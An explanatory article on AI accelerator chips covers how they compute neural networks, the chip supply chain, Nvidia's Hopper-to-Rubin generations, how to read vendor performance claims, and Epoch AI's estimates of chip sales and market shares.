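# The AI chip race and its effect on the speed of AI progress

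## What an AI chip does and who makes it

The AI chip race is the competition among companies, chiefly in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and China, to design, manufacture and buy the processors that train and run artificial intelligence models. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. Well-known examples are the data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) of the American company Nvidia, Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) and Amazon's Trainium. The research group Epoch AI's overview *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, describes these chips as the most important physical input to AI systems. If that is right, faster progress in chips should speed up progress in AI, but it is far from clear by how much.

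### Why neural networks reduce to multiplying matrices

A neural network consists of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. To compute each number on the new list, the chip multiplies every number on the old list by a weight and adds up the products. Weights, or parameters, are the values that training adjusts. Each new number has its own set of weights, so a layer with 10,000 numbers going in and 10,000 coming out has 100 million weights. These weights form a square grid, or matrix. When many lists pass through the layer together, they also form a matrix, and the chip multiplies the two matrices.

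Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes the transformer, the network design behind chatbots, as a sequence of matrix multiplications with simpler number-by-number steps in between. Nearly all the model's parameters are in those matrices. For each token (a word or part of a word), every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so *How fast can an LLM go?* calculates about two operations per parameter. A model with 200 billion parameters that uses all of them for every token needs about 400 billion operations per token. Training takes far more computation, and Peake's round figure for a frontier model is 10²⁵ multiply-and-add steps.

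The sums within a layer don't depend on each other, so a chip with enough arithmetic units can do all 10,000 at once. A general processor, or CPU, is slower at this work. In much ordinary software, each step has to wait for the one before, so CPU designers use a lot of the silicon to keep data close at hand and instructions in order. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its programming guide, a CPU runs a few tens of instruction sequences at a time, each as fast as possible. A GPU runs thousands of slower ones and uses more of its transistors for arithmetic.

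Google's first TPU had at its centre a grid of 256 × 256 units (65,536 in all), each of which multiplied two numbers and added the result to a running total, according to *Tools and Methodologies for System-Level Design* (2025). In a 2018 lecture cited by Peake, the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson said the TPU had 29 times the throughput of a CPU in running neural networks and 80 times the energy efficiency. By then the speed of a CPU on a single sequence of instructions was growing by 3% a year, compared with 52% in the 1980s, so waiting for better CPUs would have helped little.

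Such a grid works because matrix multiplication reuses its data. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications but only two million input numbers, so the chip can use each number a thousand times after fetching it. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives this as the reason the hardware is so powerful. Nvidia's GPUs spread the same work over many smaller cores. The H100 of 2022 has 132 and the later B200 has 148, according to the same textbook's *How to Think About GPUs*. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* notes that GPUs also keep features that TPUs lack, for unrelated jobs such as genomics.

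### Speed, precision and memory

Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP/s, the number of FLOPs it can do in a second. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Semiconductor Engineering's *TOPS, Memory, Throughput And Inference Efficiency* gives peak speed as the number of multiply-and-add units times the clock frequency times two. A grid of 65,536 units at a billion cycles per second would peak at about 131 trillion operations per second. The H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, according to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*. At that speed, the training run in Peake's example would take about 640 years on one H100 and about twelve days on 20,000 of them.

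In practice it would take longer. An H100 or B200 usually reaches 80 or 85% of its peak, by the textbook's estimate, and a badly matched model can do much worse. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* gives the example of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Part of that model works on blocks 64 numbers wide, but recent TPUs need multiples of 256 to fill their grids, so some of the grid sits idle.

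A FLOP/s figure also means little without the precision, the number of bits (binary digits) that the chip uses for each number. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles the throughput, according to Epoch AI. For example, Google's TPU v5e does 197 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 394 trillion on 8-bit ones. Neural networks work surprisingly well despite the rounding, and common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Makers' own figures need some care. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, double the number above, because that figure is for matrices with zeros in a regular pattern that the chip can skip.

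A chip's memory capacity, measured in bytes, limits the size of the model it can hold. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a 200-billion-parameter model takes up 400 gigabytes. Google's TPU v5p has 96 gigabytes, so storing the parameters alone takes at least five chips. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) points out that a buyer who needs more memory must also pay for more arithmetic units, even if there is no work for them.

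Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the memory and the arithmetic units. AI chips mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies right beside the processor, and the HBM in an H100 delivers about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. Set against 989 trillion operations, that is roughly 295 operations for every byte. A task that does fewer than 295 leaves arithmetic units waiting for data. Engineers call the general rule the roofline model:

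attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

### Training and inference

To train a model, the chips run a large batch of text through the network, measure how wrong its predictions are, work backwards through the layers to find each weight's share of the error, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat with the next batch. Each chip processes thousands of tokens together, so it uses each weight it fetches thousands of times, and its arithmetic speed limits how fast training goes. But the work has to be spread over thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results. A TPU v5p sends data to its neighbours about 25 times more slowly than it reads its own memory, according to How To Scale Your Model, so engineers have to divide the work carefully.

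Inference, or running the finished model, has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, much as in training. In decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and the chips must read all the weights again for every token. The textbook works through a 200-billion-parameter model on 32 TPU v4 chips. Each chip holds 12.5 gigabytes of the weights and takes about 10 milliseconds to read them, so a single user can get at most about 100 tokens per second. Based on the chips' specifications, the arithmetic for each token takes about 0.05 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

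Operators get around this by serving many users at once. Each 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and takes part in two operations per token, so the number of operations per byte equals the number of tokens in the batch. A batch of about 240 tokens is enough to keep the arithmetic units busy on a TPU v5e, while an H100 needs nearly 300.

Batching solves the problem for the weights, but not for the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that the chip rereads each time it generates a token. Each conversation in the batch needs its own cache. In long conversations the cache can take up more memory than the model's weights, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), and bandwidth then limits the speed however large the batch is.

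During inference, a person or another program is also waiting for the answer, which is not a concern in training. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) notes that before large language models, inference usually ran on one chip. Big models now need several, and in decode, keeping delays short on the links between chips matters more than how much data the links can carry. For these reasons, FLOP/s is a rather poor guide to how many users a chip can serve. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a November 2026 estimate that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

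### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs the B200, a typical product of the supply chain, but manufactures almost none of it. Its engineers decide what the chip should do, write an abstract model of the circuits, and turn the model into a physical layout with specialised software. Cadence and Synopsys are the leading suppliers of that software, which the think tank MacroPolo lists among the industry's chokepoints. Grunewald and Phenicie estimate that designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer. Each design is made for one process node (a generation of manufacturing technology) at one foundry (a company that manufactures other firms' designs), so changing foundries late means redoing much of the work. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design accelerators, so buyers have several designers to choose from. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom is Google's partner on the TPU, and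 Marvell and Alchip support Amazon's in-house chip team, Annapurna Labs.

The foundry prints the layout in layers onto a wafer, a 300-millimetre disc of silicon. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it with ultraviolet light, and etches away the material that the developed chemical leaves bare. Then it adds another layer of material and repeats the process, which takes hundreds of steps in all. Light with a shorter wavelength produces a finer pattern.

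Chipmakers need a machine from ASML, a Dutch company, to print the finest patterns. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) systems use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the previous generation. According to ASML's *Light and lasers*, the machine ejects droplets of molten tin, about 25 microns across, and hits each with two laser pulses. The first flattens the droplet, and the second, which is stronger, vaporises it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. This happens 50,000 times a second. IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* adds that the light has to travel to the wafer through a near-vacuum because gases absorb it.

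ASML is still the only company that sells EUV machines, although Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had developed a prototype (cited in the encyclopedia article *Extreme ultraviolet lithography*). ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, when its quarterly revenue reached a record, according to HardverFokusz's *Rekordot döntött az ASML 2026 harmadik negyedévében* (2026). According to MacroPolo, each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build, so ASML cannot quickly raise output when orders increase. *ASML raises revenue forecast amid sustained AI demand* (van der Ceelen, 2026) reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects planned supply to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028.

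The foundry for the B200, and for nearly every other leading accelerator, is TSMC of Taiwan. MacroPolo counted only one other company, Samsung, that could manufacture at 5 nanometres and below at scale. Intel also has a foundry business. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the B200, use TSMC's 4N and 4NP processes, while AMD's MI350 and Google's seventh TPU use the newer 3-nanometre node. The foundry makes the processor dies roughly 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships.

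Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. They stack memory dies and join them with vertical connections through the silicon. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip. Most of it goes to TSMC for advanced packaging, which joins the processor dies and the HBM in one unit. TSMC's version, CoWoS, places them side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them. TSMC essentially controls the world's CoWoS capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. Intel has a substitute, EMIB, that doesn't need the large interposer, and packaging firms such as ASE and Amkor offer others. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are now the three most valuable companies in Asia that are not state-owned, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*.

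There are more suppliers to choose from after packaging. Server assemblers mount the accelerators on boards, add CPUs and networking, and fill racks. zynetwork's *AI Factory Supply Chain Visualization* lists eight such firms, including Foxconn, Quanta and Dell. The racks go to a data centre, which supplies the switches, storage, cooling and electricity (around 1,000 watts per accelerator at full load). Many data centre owners are hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Specialised cloud firms such as CoreWeave and some AI developers also run data centres. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the largest AI data centre in the world.

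### The competitors and what they compete for

Nvidia makes merchant chips, which are for sale to any buyer. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's products made up about two-thirds of the AI computing power in use at the end of 2025. Google, Amazon and other cloud companies design custom chips, mainly for their own data centres. AMD and start-ups such as Cerebras, which makes a single chip the size of a whole wafer, offer buyers an alternative to Nvidia. Chinese makers, led by Huawei, are trying to replace the American chips that export controls restrict.

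"Race" can mean a contest over performance, measured in computation per dollar or per watt, or a contest over volume. Because the chips differ so much, analysts measure volume in H100-equivalents, amounts of computing power equal to one H100. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI counts as 2 million H100-equivalents. Most companies competing on volume depend on the same foundry and the same three memory makers, so when supplies are short, wafers allocated to Google are unavailable to Nvidia.

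The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and with several allies it also controls exports of HBM and of the machines that make chips. As a result, Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain from Nvidia's. ASML is not allowed to sell its EUV machines to China, but China still provides about a fifth of its revenue. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would restrict more of ASML's equipment.

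## How each generation of chips improves on the last

Nvidia's H100 went on sale in 2022 and its latest data-centre chip, Rubin, in 2026. Between the two, the peak speed of a single chip rose fourfold on 16-bit numbers and almost ninefold on 8-bit numbers, memory bandwidth rose nearly sixfold, and maximum power draw more than tripled. The gains came from denser circuits, a second die in each package, smaller number formats, faster memory, and links that let 72 chips work on one model. Some of these methods have much more room for improvement than others.

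The table gives speeds in PFLOP/s (thousands of trillions of operations per second) for ordinary "dense" matrices, which have no zeros to skip. Most of the figures come from Nvidia's comparison of its Hopper and Blackwell generations and its product page for Rubin. Rubin's process node and power limit come from *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. GB200 and GB300 are the versions of Blackwell that Nvidia sells with its own CPU, and the figures are for one GPU.

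| | H100 (Hopper) | GB200 (Blackwell) | GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | 4N | 4NP | 4NP | 3-nanometre |
| Main dies | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Transistors | 80 billion | 208 billion | 208 billion | 336 billion |
| 16-bit PFLOP/s | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 8-bit PFLOP/s | 2 | 5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 4-bit PFLOP/s | none | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 192 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
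| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Link to other GPUs | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| Maximum power | 700 W | 1,200 W | 1,400 W | 2,300 W |
| Launch | March 2022 | March 2024 | March 2025 | January 2026 |
| First volume sales | late 2022 | Q4 2024 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2026 |

### Denser circuits and a second die

A smaller process node fits more transistors into the same area, and each one takes less energy to switch. Designers can use the gain for more arithmetic units, a faster clock or lower power. Blackwell gained little from this because its 4NP process is a version of the same node as Hopper's 4N. Each Blackwell die has 104 billion transistors, 30% more than Hopper's. Rubin was a bigger step. According to Chu and colleagues, it has 224 cores, compared with 160 in the full Blackwell design and 148 in the B200 as sold, and its clock is 25% faster.

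Heat limits how much chips can improve by adding transistors. Rubin has 4.2 times as many transistors as the H100 and draws up to 3.3 times as much power, so power per transistor has fallen by only about a fifth.

Die size is also limited, because a lithography machine can expose only about eight square centimetres of the wafer at a time. The H100's die is already close to that limit, so Nvidia built Blackwell from two dies of this size, with a connection that carries 10 terabytes per second between them. Programs treat the pair as one chip. This design uses about twice the silicon and a lot more power, so performance improves less per dollar than per chip. Its main advantage is that data moves between the dies several times faster than between two separate chips.

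Larger packages also tend to bend as they heat up, so Nvidia added a stiffener and a two-part lid to Rubin. In its 2025 roadmap, Nvidia planned to go further by putting four dies in a later chip called Rubin Ultra, the hardware news site Wccftech reported.

### Fewer bits per number

A circuit that multiplies short numbers is smaller than one that multiplies long numbers, so more fit on a die. Short numbers also take up less memory and bandwidth, but they reduce accuracy. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, which is far too few for a network whose weights range from tiny to large.

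Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, uses scale factors to compensate for having only sixteen available values. The chip stores weights in blocks of sixteen, and each block has its own 8-bit multiplier, so the values can cover a narrow range in one block and a wide range in the next. A further 32-bit multiplier applies to the whole matrix. The block multipliers add half a bit per weight, for a total of about 4.5 bits, so Nvidia says the format reduces memory use by a factor of about 1.8 compared with 8-bit numbers, rather than 2. Nvidia also says the loss of accuracy compared with 8 bits is often less than 1%.

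Much of Rubin's improvement depends on low-precision number formats. Its 4-bit speed is 3.5 times Blackwell's, which Chu and colleagues attribute to 1.4 times as many cores, a clock 1.25 times as fast, and arithmetic units twice as wide. But Nvidia doubled the width only for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. A developer who still trains in 16 bits gets a chip just 1.6 times as fast as Blackwell, with a power limit almost twice as high. Blackwell Ultra was an even narrower upgrade. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, only its 4-bit speed and memory improved, while 8-bit and 16-bit speed stayed the same.

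Engineers can't repeat this trick many times, because a 2-bit number would have only four values.

### Memory bandwidth and a worked example

HBM bandwidth is the number of stacks times the number of data wires per stack times the speed of each wire. Rubin's HBM4 has 2,048 wires per stack, twice as many as the previous type. At the standard speed of 8 gigabits per second per wire, a stack delivers about 2 terabytes per second, so Rubin's eight stacks would deliver about 16. Nvidia asked its suppliers for at least 10 gigabits per second per wire, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia wants 10Gbps HBM4 to blunt AMD’s MI450, report claims*.

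Rubin's advertised memory bandwidth was 13 terabytes per second in March 2025 and 22 in Nvidia's technical description of January 2026. Chu and colleagues heard that memory makers were struggling to reach that speed and expected early shipments to come closer to 20. The product page now lists 19.2, or about 9.4 gigabits per second on each wire.

A simple calculation gives an idea of what bandwidth is worth. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read all of it:

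maximum tokens per second = bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

The limit for an H100 is 3,350 ÷ 70, or about 48 tokens per second. Arithmetic speed hardly matters with only one user. The H200, a 2024 version of the same chip, has the same arithmetic speed, but its listed bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second raises the limit to about 69. The limit is 114 for Blackwell and 274 for Rubin.

Batching raises total output until the arithmetic units are fully busy, which happens on an H100 at about 295 users and 14,000 tokens per second. An H200 reaches the same maximum output with about 206 users. If nothing else limited output, the H200 would be no better than the H100 for large batches.

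The key-value cache changes the result. Suppose each conversation needs one gigabyte of cache. On an H100 with 80 gigabytes, the weights leave room for ten conversations. The chip reads all 80 gigabytes in 24 milliseconds and produces one token for each conversation, or about 420 tokens per second in total. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, so 71 conversations fit. A full reading takes 29 milliseconds, and the total is about 2,400 tokens per second. That is nearly six times as many tokens from a chip with 43% more bandwidth. Each user's answer arrives more slowly, at 34 tokens per second compared with 42 on the H100.

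The H200's gain over the H100 depends on the workload. Nvidia says the H200 doubles the H100's output on Llama 2 70B. AMAX's *HPC Datasheet NVIDIA H200* (2024) shows that the test used a batch size of 8 on the H100 and 32 on the H200. The prompts were about 2,000 tokens long and the answers only 128, so the chips spent much of their time processing prompts (prefill), where the H200 has no advantage.

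An earlier Epoch AI study of chip trends found that memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic over the long run, a problem engineers call the memory wall. Rubin hasn't reversed this trend for small number formats. At 8 bits, a Rubin chip needs a batch of about 455 tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with 295 for an H100.

### A rack that works as one machine

Another way to read the weights faster is to divide them among several chips. If eight H100s each hold an eighth of the 70-gigabyte model, they can read it in 2.6 milliseconds, and the limit for one user rises from 48 to about 380 tokens per second. But the chips have to exchange and combine their results before they can go on to the next layer. A model with 80 layers and two exchanges per layer needs 160 exchanges for every token. If each took 10 microseconds, they would add 1.6 milliseconds and cut the limit to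 about 240 tokens per second.

Slow links between chips would cancel most of the gain from adding more of them. In the Hopper generation, Nvidia's fast link, NVLink, usually joined the eight GPUs of one server, and anything larger used an ordinary data-centre network. The GB200 NVL72 extended NVLink to 72 GPUs in a rack. This helps most with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. The experts are on different chips, so every token has to travel between chips many times. According to Nvidia's specifications, a Rubin GPU can exchange 3 terabytes per second with the others in its rack, but only 0.45 with the rest of the data centre. The 72 GPUs in a Rubin rack have 20.7 terabytes of memory in total.

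The limits at this scale are largely mechanical and electrical. The GB200 rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, which many data centres couldn't supply or cool, so Nvidia also offered a version that spread the 72 GPUs over two racks. Cables were the most common point of failure when manufacturers assembled the Blackwell racks, according to Chu and colleagues. Nvidia removed the cables from Rubin's compute trays, and its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said this cut the time to assemble a tray from two hours to five minutes.

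### The yearly release cycle

Nvidia used to release a new generation of data-centre chips about every two years. It now plans a new product every year, but not every product is a new design. Blackwell Ultra is made with the same process as Blackwell, has the same number of transistors and does 8-bit calculations at the same speed.

Sales dates give a better idea of the pace. Hopper was in its thirteenth quarter at the time of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, according to VectorShift's summary, so its first quarter ended in October 2022. Epoch AI's sales estimates show the first GB200s in the fourth quarter of 2024 and the first GB300s two quarters later. Rubin followed in the third quarter of 2026. The gap between new designs thus shrank from about nine quarters between Hopper and Blackwell to about seven between Blackwell and Rubin, which is still much longer than a year.

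Buyers also wait months for a chip after its announcement, and its specifications can change in the meantime. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024 and sold it in volume at the end of that year. It published specifications for Rubin in March 2025, launched it in January 2026, and said in August that the chip was "now in full production". Customers who planned data centres around the first specifications got a chip with different memory bandwidth and higher power consumption. The link speed also fell, from the 3.6 terabytes per second given in January to 3 terabytes per second.

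Once production starts, though, volumes now grow very quickly. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent $1.8 billion on Hopper chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $13.4 billion in the fourth. GB200 sales were $7.7 billion in their first quarter. Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in their first quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026), although this sum includes more than the GPUs. By 1 December, Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, or at least 72,000 GPUs, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026).

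It's less clear whether Nvidia can keep to its schedule for the next step. In July 2026 there were rumours that its larger Kyber rack had slipped from 2027 to 2028. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huang said the roadmap was intact but did not address the rumour. Wccftech has reported that poor yields at the memory makers forced Nvidia to plan for 12-layer memory stacks in Rubin Ultra instead of the 16-layer stacks it had wanted. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, again called the roadmap "on track".

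### Where the headline multiples come from

Nvidia's advertised gains are much larger than those in the table. When Rubin launched, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia promised 50 PFLOP/s for inference, five times as fast as Blackwell. But Rubin would reach 50 PFLOP/s only if it can skip many zeros, whereas Blackwell's 10 PFLOP/s is a dense figure, meaning it doesn't depend on skipping zeros. On a like-for-like basis, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast.

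Earlier Nvidia chips could skip zeros only if half the values in a matrix were zero in a fixed pattern. Forcing a model into that pattern made it less accurate, and Chu and colleagues say programmers largely ignored the feature. Rubin finds zeros in the data as they pass through and leaves the other values alone, so accuracy shouldn't suffer. The speed-up depends on how many zeros it finds, and Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt it will come near the advertised figure. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), an independent breakdown of Nvidia's numbers, puts Rubin's gain in FLOP/s over Blackwell Ultra at 1.6 to 5 times.

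Larger multiples usually come from comparing whole systems. Nvidia advertises the GB200 rack as 30 times as fast as the H100 for inference but only 4 times as fast for training, although the chips are the same in both cases. The training figure compares two clusters of about 32,800 GPUs each. For inference, Nvidia compared a rack of 72 linked GPUs with H100 servers on a slower network, ran a very large model on both, and required a token every 50 milliseconds. The older servers do badly under that deadline because they spend so much time exchanging data. The rack can also use 4-bit numbers, which the H100 can't. With a smaller model or a longer time limit, the ratio would be lower.

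Nvidia's claim of a 50-fold gain for the GB300 over Hopper is harder to defend, because it multiplies a tenfold gain in speed per user by a fivefold gain in tokens per megawatt. A data centre with a fixed power supply would produce five times as many tokens, not 50 times as many, and each user's tokens would arrive ten times as fast. The figures are also projections, and they compare the GB300 using 4-bit numbers and newer serving software with Hopper using 8-bit numbers and older software.

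Nvidia claims that Rubin cuts the cost per token to a tenth of Blackwell's and needs a quarter as many GPUs for training. The training claim is close to the 3.5-fold gain in arithmetic speed and seems plausible for a model trained at low precision. No single specification improved tenfold, so the claim about cost per token must depend on the test Nvidia chose, which used one model (Kimi K2 Thinking) and what Nvidia calls "highly interactive" use.

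These claims are also misleading when multiplied across generations. Nvidia advertised the H100 as up to 30 times as fast for inference as its predecessor, the A100. Multiplying the inference claims for Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin (30, 30 and 10) gives 9,000, although they don't all measure the same thing. Over the same three generations, the 16-bit speed of a chip rose about twelvefold.

### Performance per dollar and per watt

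Epoch AI estimates that the peak performance buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips grew by about 49% a year after inflation from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years. For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the total peak performance of all the AI chips sold, across 24 models from several makers, by what buyers paid.

The measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's score. For users who can move to a smaller format without losing accuracy, the gain was larger than 49%. But the measure relies on peak speeds and estimated prices, and it counts Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what they cost those companies, which makes them look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

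Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most buyers were still getting Hopper chips, and then roughly doubled each year as they switched to Blackwell. The trend could easily change, since it is fitted to twelve quarters and one big transition, and the data end before Rubin. Epoch AI earlier estimated growth of 30% a year for leading chips over a longer period.

Tests on real models help check peak figures. InferenceX, a benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, measured the cost of running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B in April 2026. Nvidia quotes the results as about 9 cents per million tokens on an H100 and 2 cents on a B200, a ratio of 4.5. Rounding alone means the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3.4 to 6.3. The two chips also ran different software, and the B200 served each user slightly more slowly. Still, the reduction in cost per token is larger than the 2.5-fold rise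 in 8-bit speed, even though the B200 is more expensive.

Estimates for energy efficiency vary more. In *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, Robi Rahman of Epoch AI found that the efficiency of leading chips improved by 40% a year. Epoch AI's earlier study estimated that the efficiency of AI GPUs doubled every three years, or improved by about 26% a year.

Based on the table, one reason for the spread may be the number format used in the comparison. On 16-bit numbers, an H100 does 1.4 trillion operations per second for each watt and a Rubin chip at full power does 1.7 trillion, an improvement of about 5% a year. On 8-bit numbers, the figures are 2.8 and 7.6 trillion, or 28% a year. Comparing Rubin's 4-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed gives 52% a year. Most of the recent progress per watt has therefore come from number formats and the circuits built for them,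 and a slowdown there would be hard to offset with other improvements.

Operators can save some energy by running chips more slowly. Rubin has a standard setting of 1,800 watts and a maximum of 2,300. The higher setting raises a rack's power draw by 20% but its performance by much less, according to Chu and colleagues. Several hyperscalers and AI labs already run their GPUs below maximum power, partly because they are short of electricity.

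## How much AI computing power is sold, and by whom

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold AI accelerators with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation by then if buyers took one quarter to install their chips, or about 12 million if they took two. These figures are estimates, because the designers don't regularly publish how many chips they sell. When the total sold was 15 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the power draw of the chips alone at more than 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City.

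### How outsiders count the chips

Nvidia does publish its revenue every quarter, and it separates computing products from networking. The calculation in Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from the computing revenue and takes off a few per cent for software and cloud services. Nvidia's executives usually say on earnings calls how sales are shifting between generations, so Epoch AI uses their comments to split the revenue by chip model. The rest is simple arithmetic:

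chips sold = revenue from the model ÷ average price

H100-equivalents = chips sold × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 541,000 B300 (Blackwell Ultra) chips in the third quarter of 2025 at about $43,000 each, for a total of $23.3 billion. A B300 does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so these chips count as 1.37 million H100-equivalents.

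The price is the weakest part of this estimate. Nvidia has no public price list for these chips, and large buyers negotiate discounts. Some customers also buy complete servers from Nvidia, so part of its revenue comes from components other than GPUs. According to one breakdown, an eight-GPU H100 server sold for about 38% more than its GPUs alone.

In late 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave figures that allow a rare check of the method. He said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips for $100 billion, excluding China, an average of $25,000 per chip. Epoch AI's revenue model gives about $126 billion for the same chips. At $25,000 each, that would buy 5 million chips, which seems too many to round down to 4 million. At $30,000 each, it would buy 4.2 million, which is much closer to Huang's count.

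Some of the extra $26 billion probably didn't come from Hopper GPUs. One 2023 estimate implies that other server parts made up less than a tenth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which would be up to about $13 billion here. Software and cloud services could account for another $5 billion. Epoch AI also leaves out the L40, a cheaper data-centre GPU, although one analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 to 3 billion for 2023. If all three were at the top of their ranges, only about $5 billion would be left, which rounding in Huang's figures could easily explain. Epoch AI may also have credited Hopper with some revenue from the A100 or Blackwell, but Nvidia was fairly specific about the split.

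Epoch AI estimates a total of 4.3 million Hopper chips, at average prices that fell from about $31,000 in 2023 to about $26,000 in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the researchers fixed an error in January 2026 that had made their prices too high, found that the corrected count exceeded Nvidia's own figure, and raised their price assumptions to bring the count down. The estimate's close match with Huang's 4 million is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if Epoch AI had set its prices independently of Nvidia's figure.

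Blackwell is a fairer test of the model. Huang's figure of 6 million by October 2025 counts each of the two dies in a package, so it equals 3 million chips. The model's estimate is 2.54 million, about 15% too low. Its Hopper estimate is slightly too high, which partly offsets this error, so its total for the two generations is about 7% too low in H100-equivalents.

### Chips without a market price

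Google orders its TPUs through Broadcom and doesn't publish the numbers, so Epoch AI estimates them from Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI chips in its 2024 financial year, and its executives said that accelerators made up roughly 65 to 70% of its AI chip revenue. Epoch AI subtracts about $1 billion that Meta paid and attributes the remaining $7 to 7.5 billion to Google.

Epoch AI estimates the price of a chip by adding up the cost of the processor dies, memory, packaging and other parts, then applying an estimate of Broadcom's profit margin. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's seventh-generation TPU is about $12,000. A semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000, and at that price the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

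Epoch AI found Amazon's chip numbers the hardest to estimate. It first estimated from satellite images and company statements about data centres that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but in February 2026 Amazon said it had 1.4 million. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on other analysts, whose estimates for the company's main 2024 chip ranged from 200,000 to 450,000 units.

Epoch AI says most of its 90% confidence intervals run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. The Trainium2 revision was larger than that, but it changed the world total by less than 4% because Trainium2 is a small part of the total and each chip counts as only about two-thirds of an H100.

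### Is Nvidia's share 65% or 90%?

The table gives approximate totals for the end of 2025, except for AMD, whose figures run to September. Nvidia's total comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) and Google's from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The other totals are sums or conversions of Epoch AI's chip counts.

| Designer | Computing power sold (millions of H100-equivalents) | Share of the total |
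|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | over 13 | about 65% |
| Google | almost 4 | just under 20% |
| AMD | about 1 | about 5% |
| Amazon (Trainium2 only) | about 0.9 | about 5% |
| Huawei | about 0.7 | 3 to 4% |

Google seems to have kept its share since then. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 2.5 times Epoch AI's estimate for the same quarter of 2025, and the whole market has been growing at about that rate.

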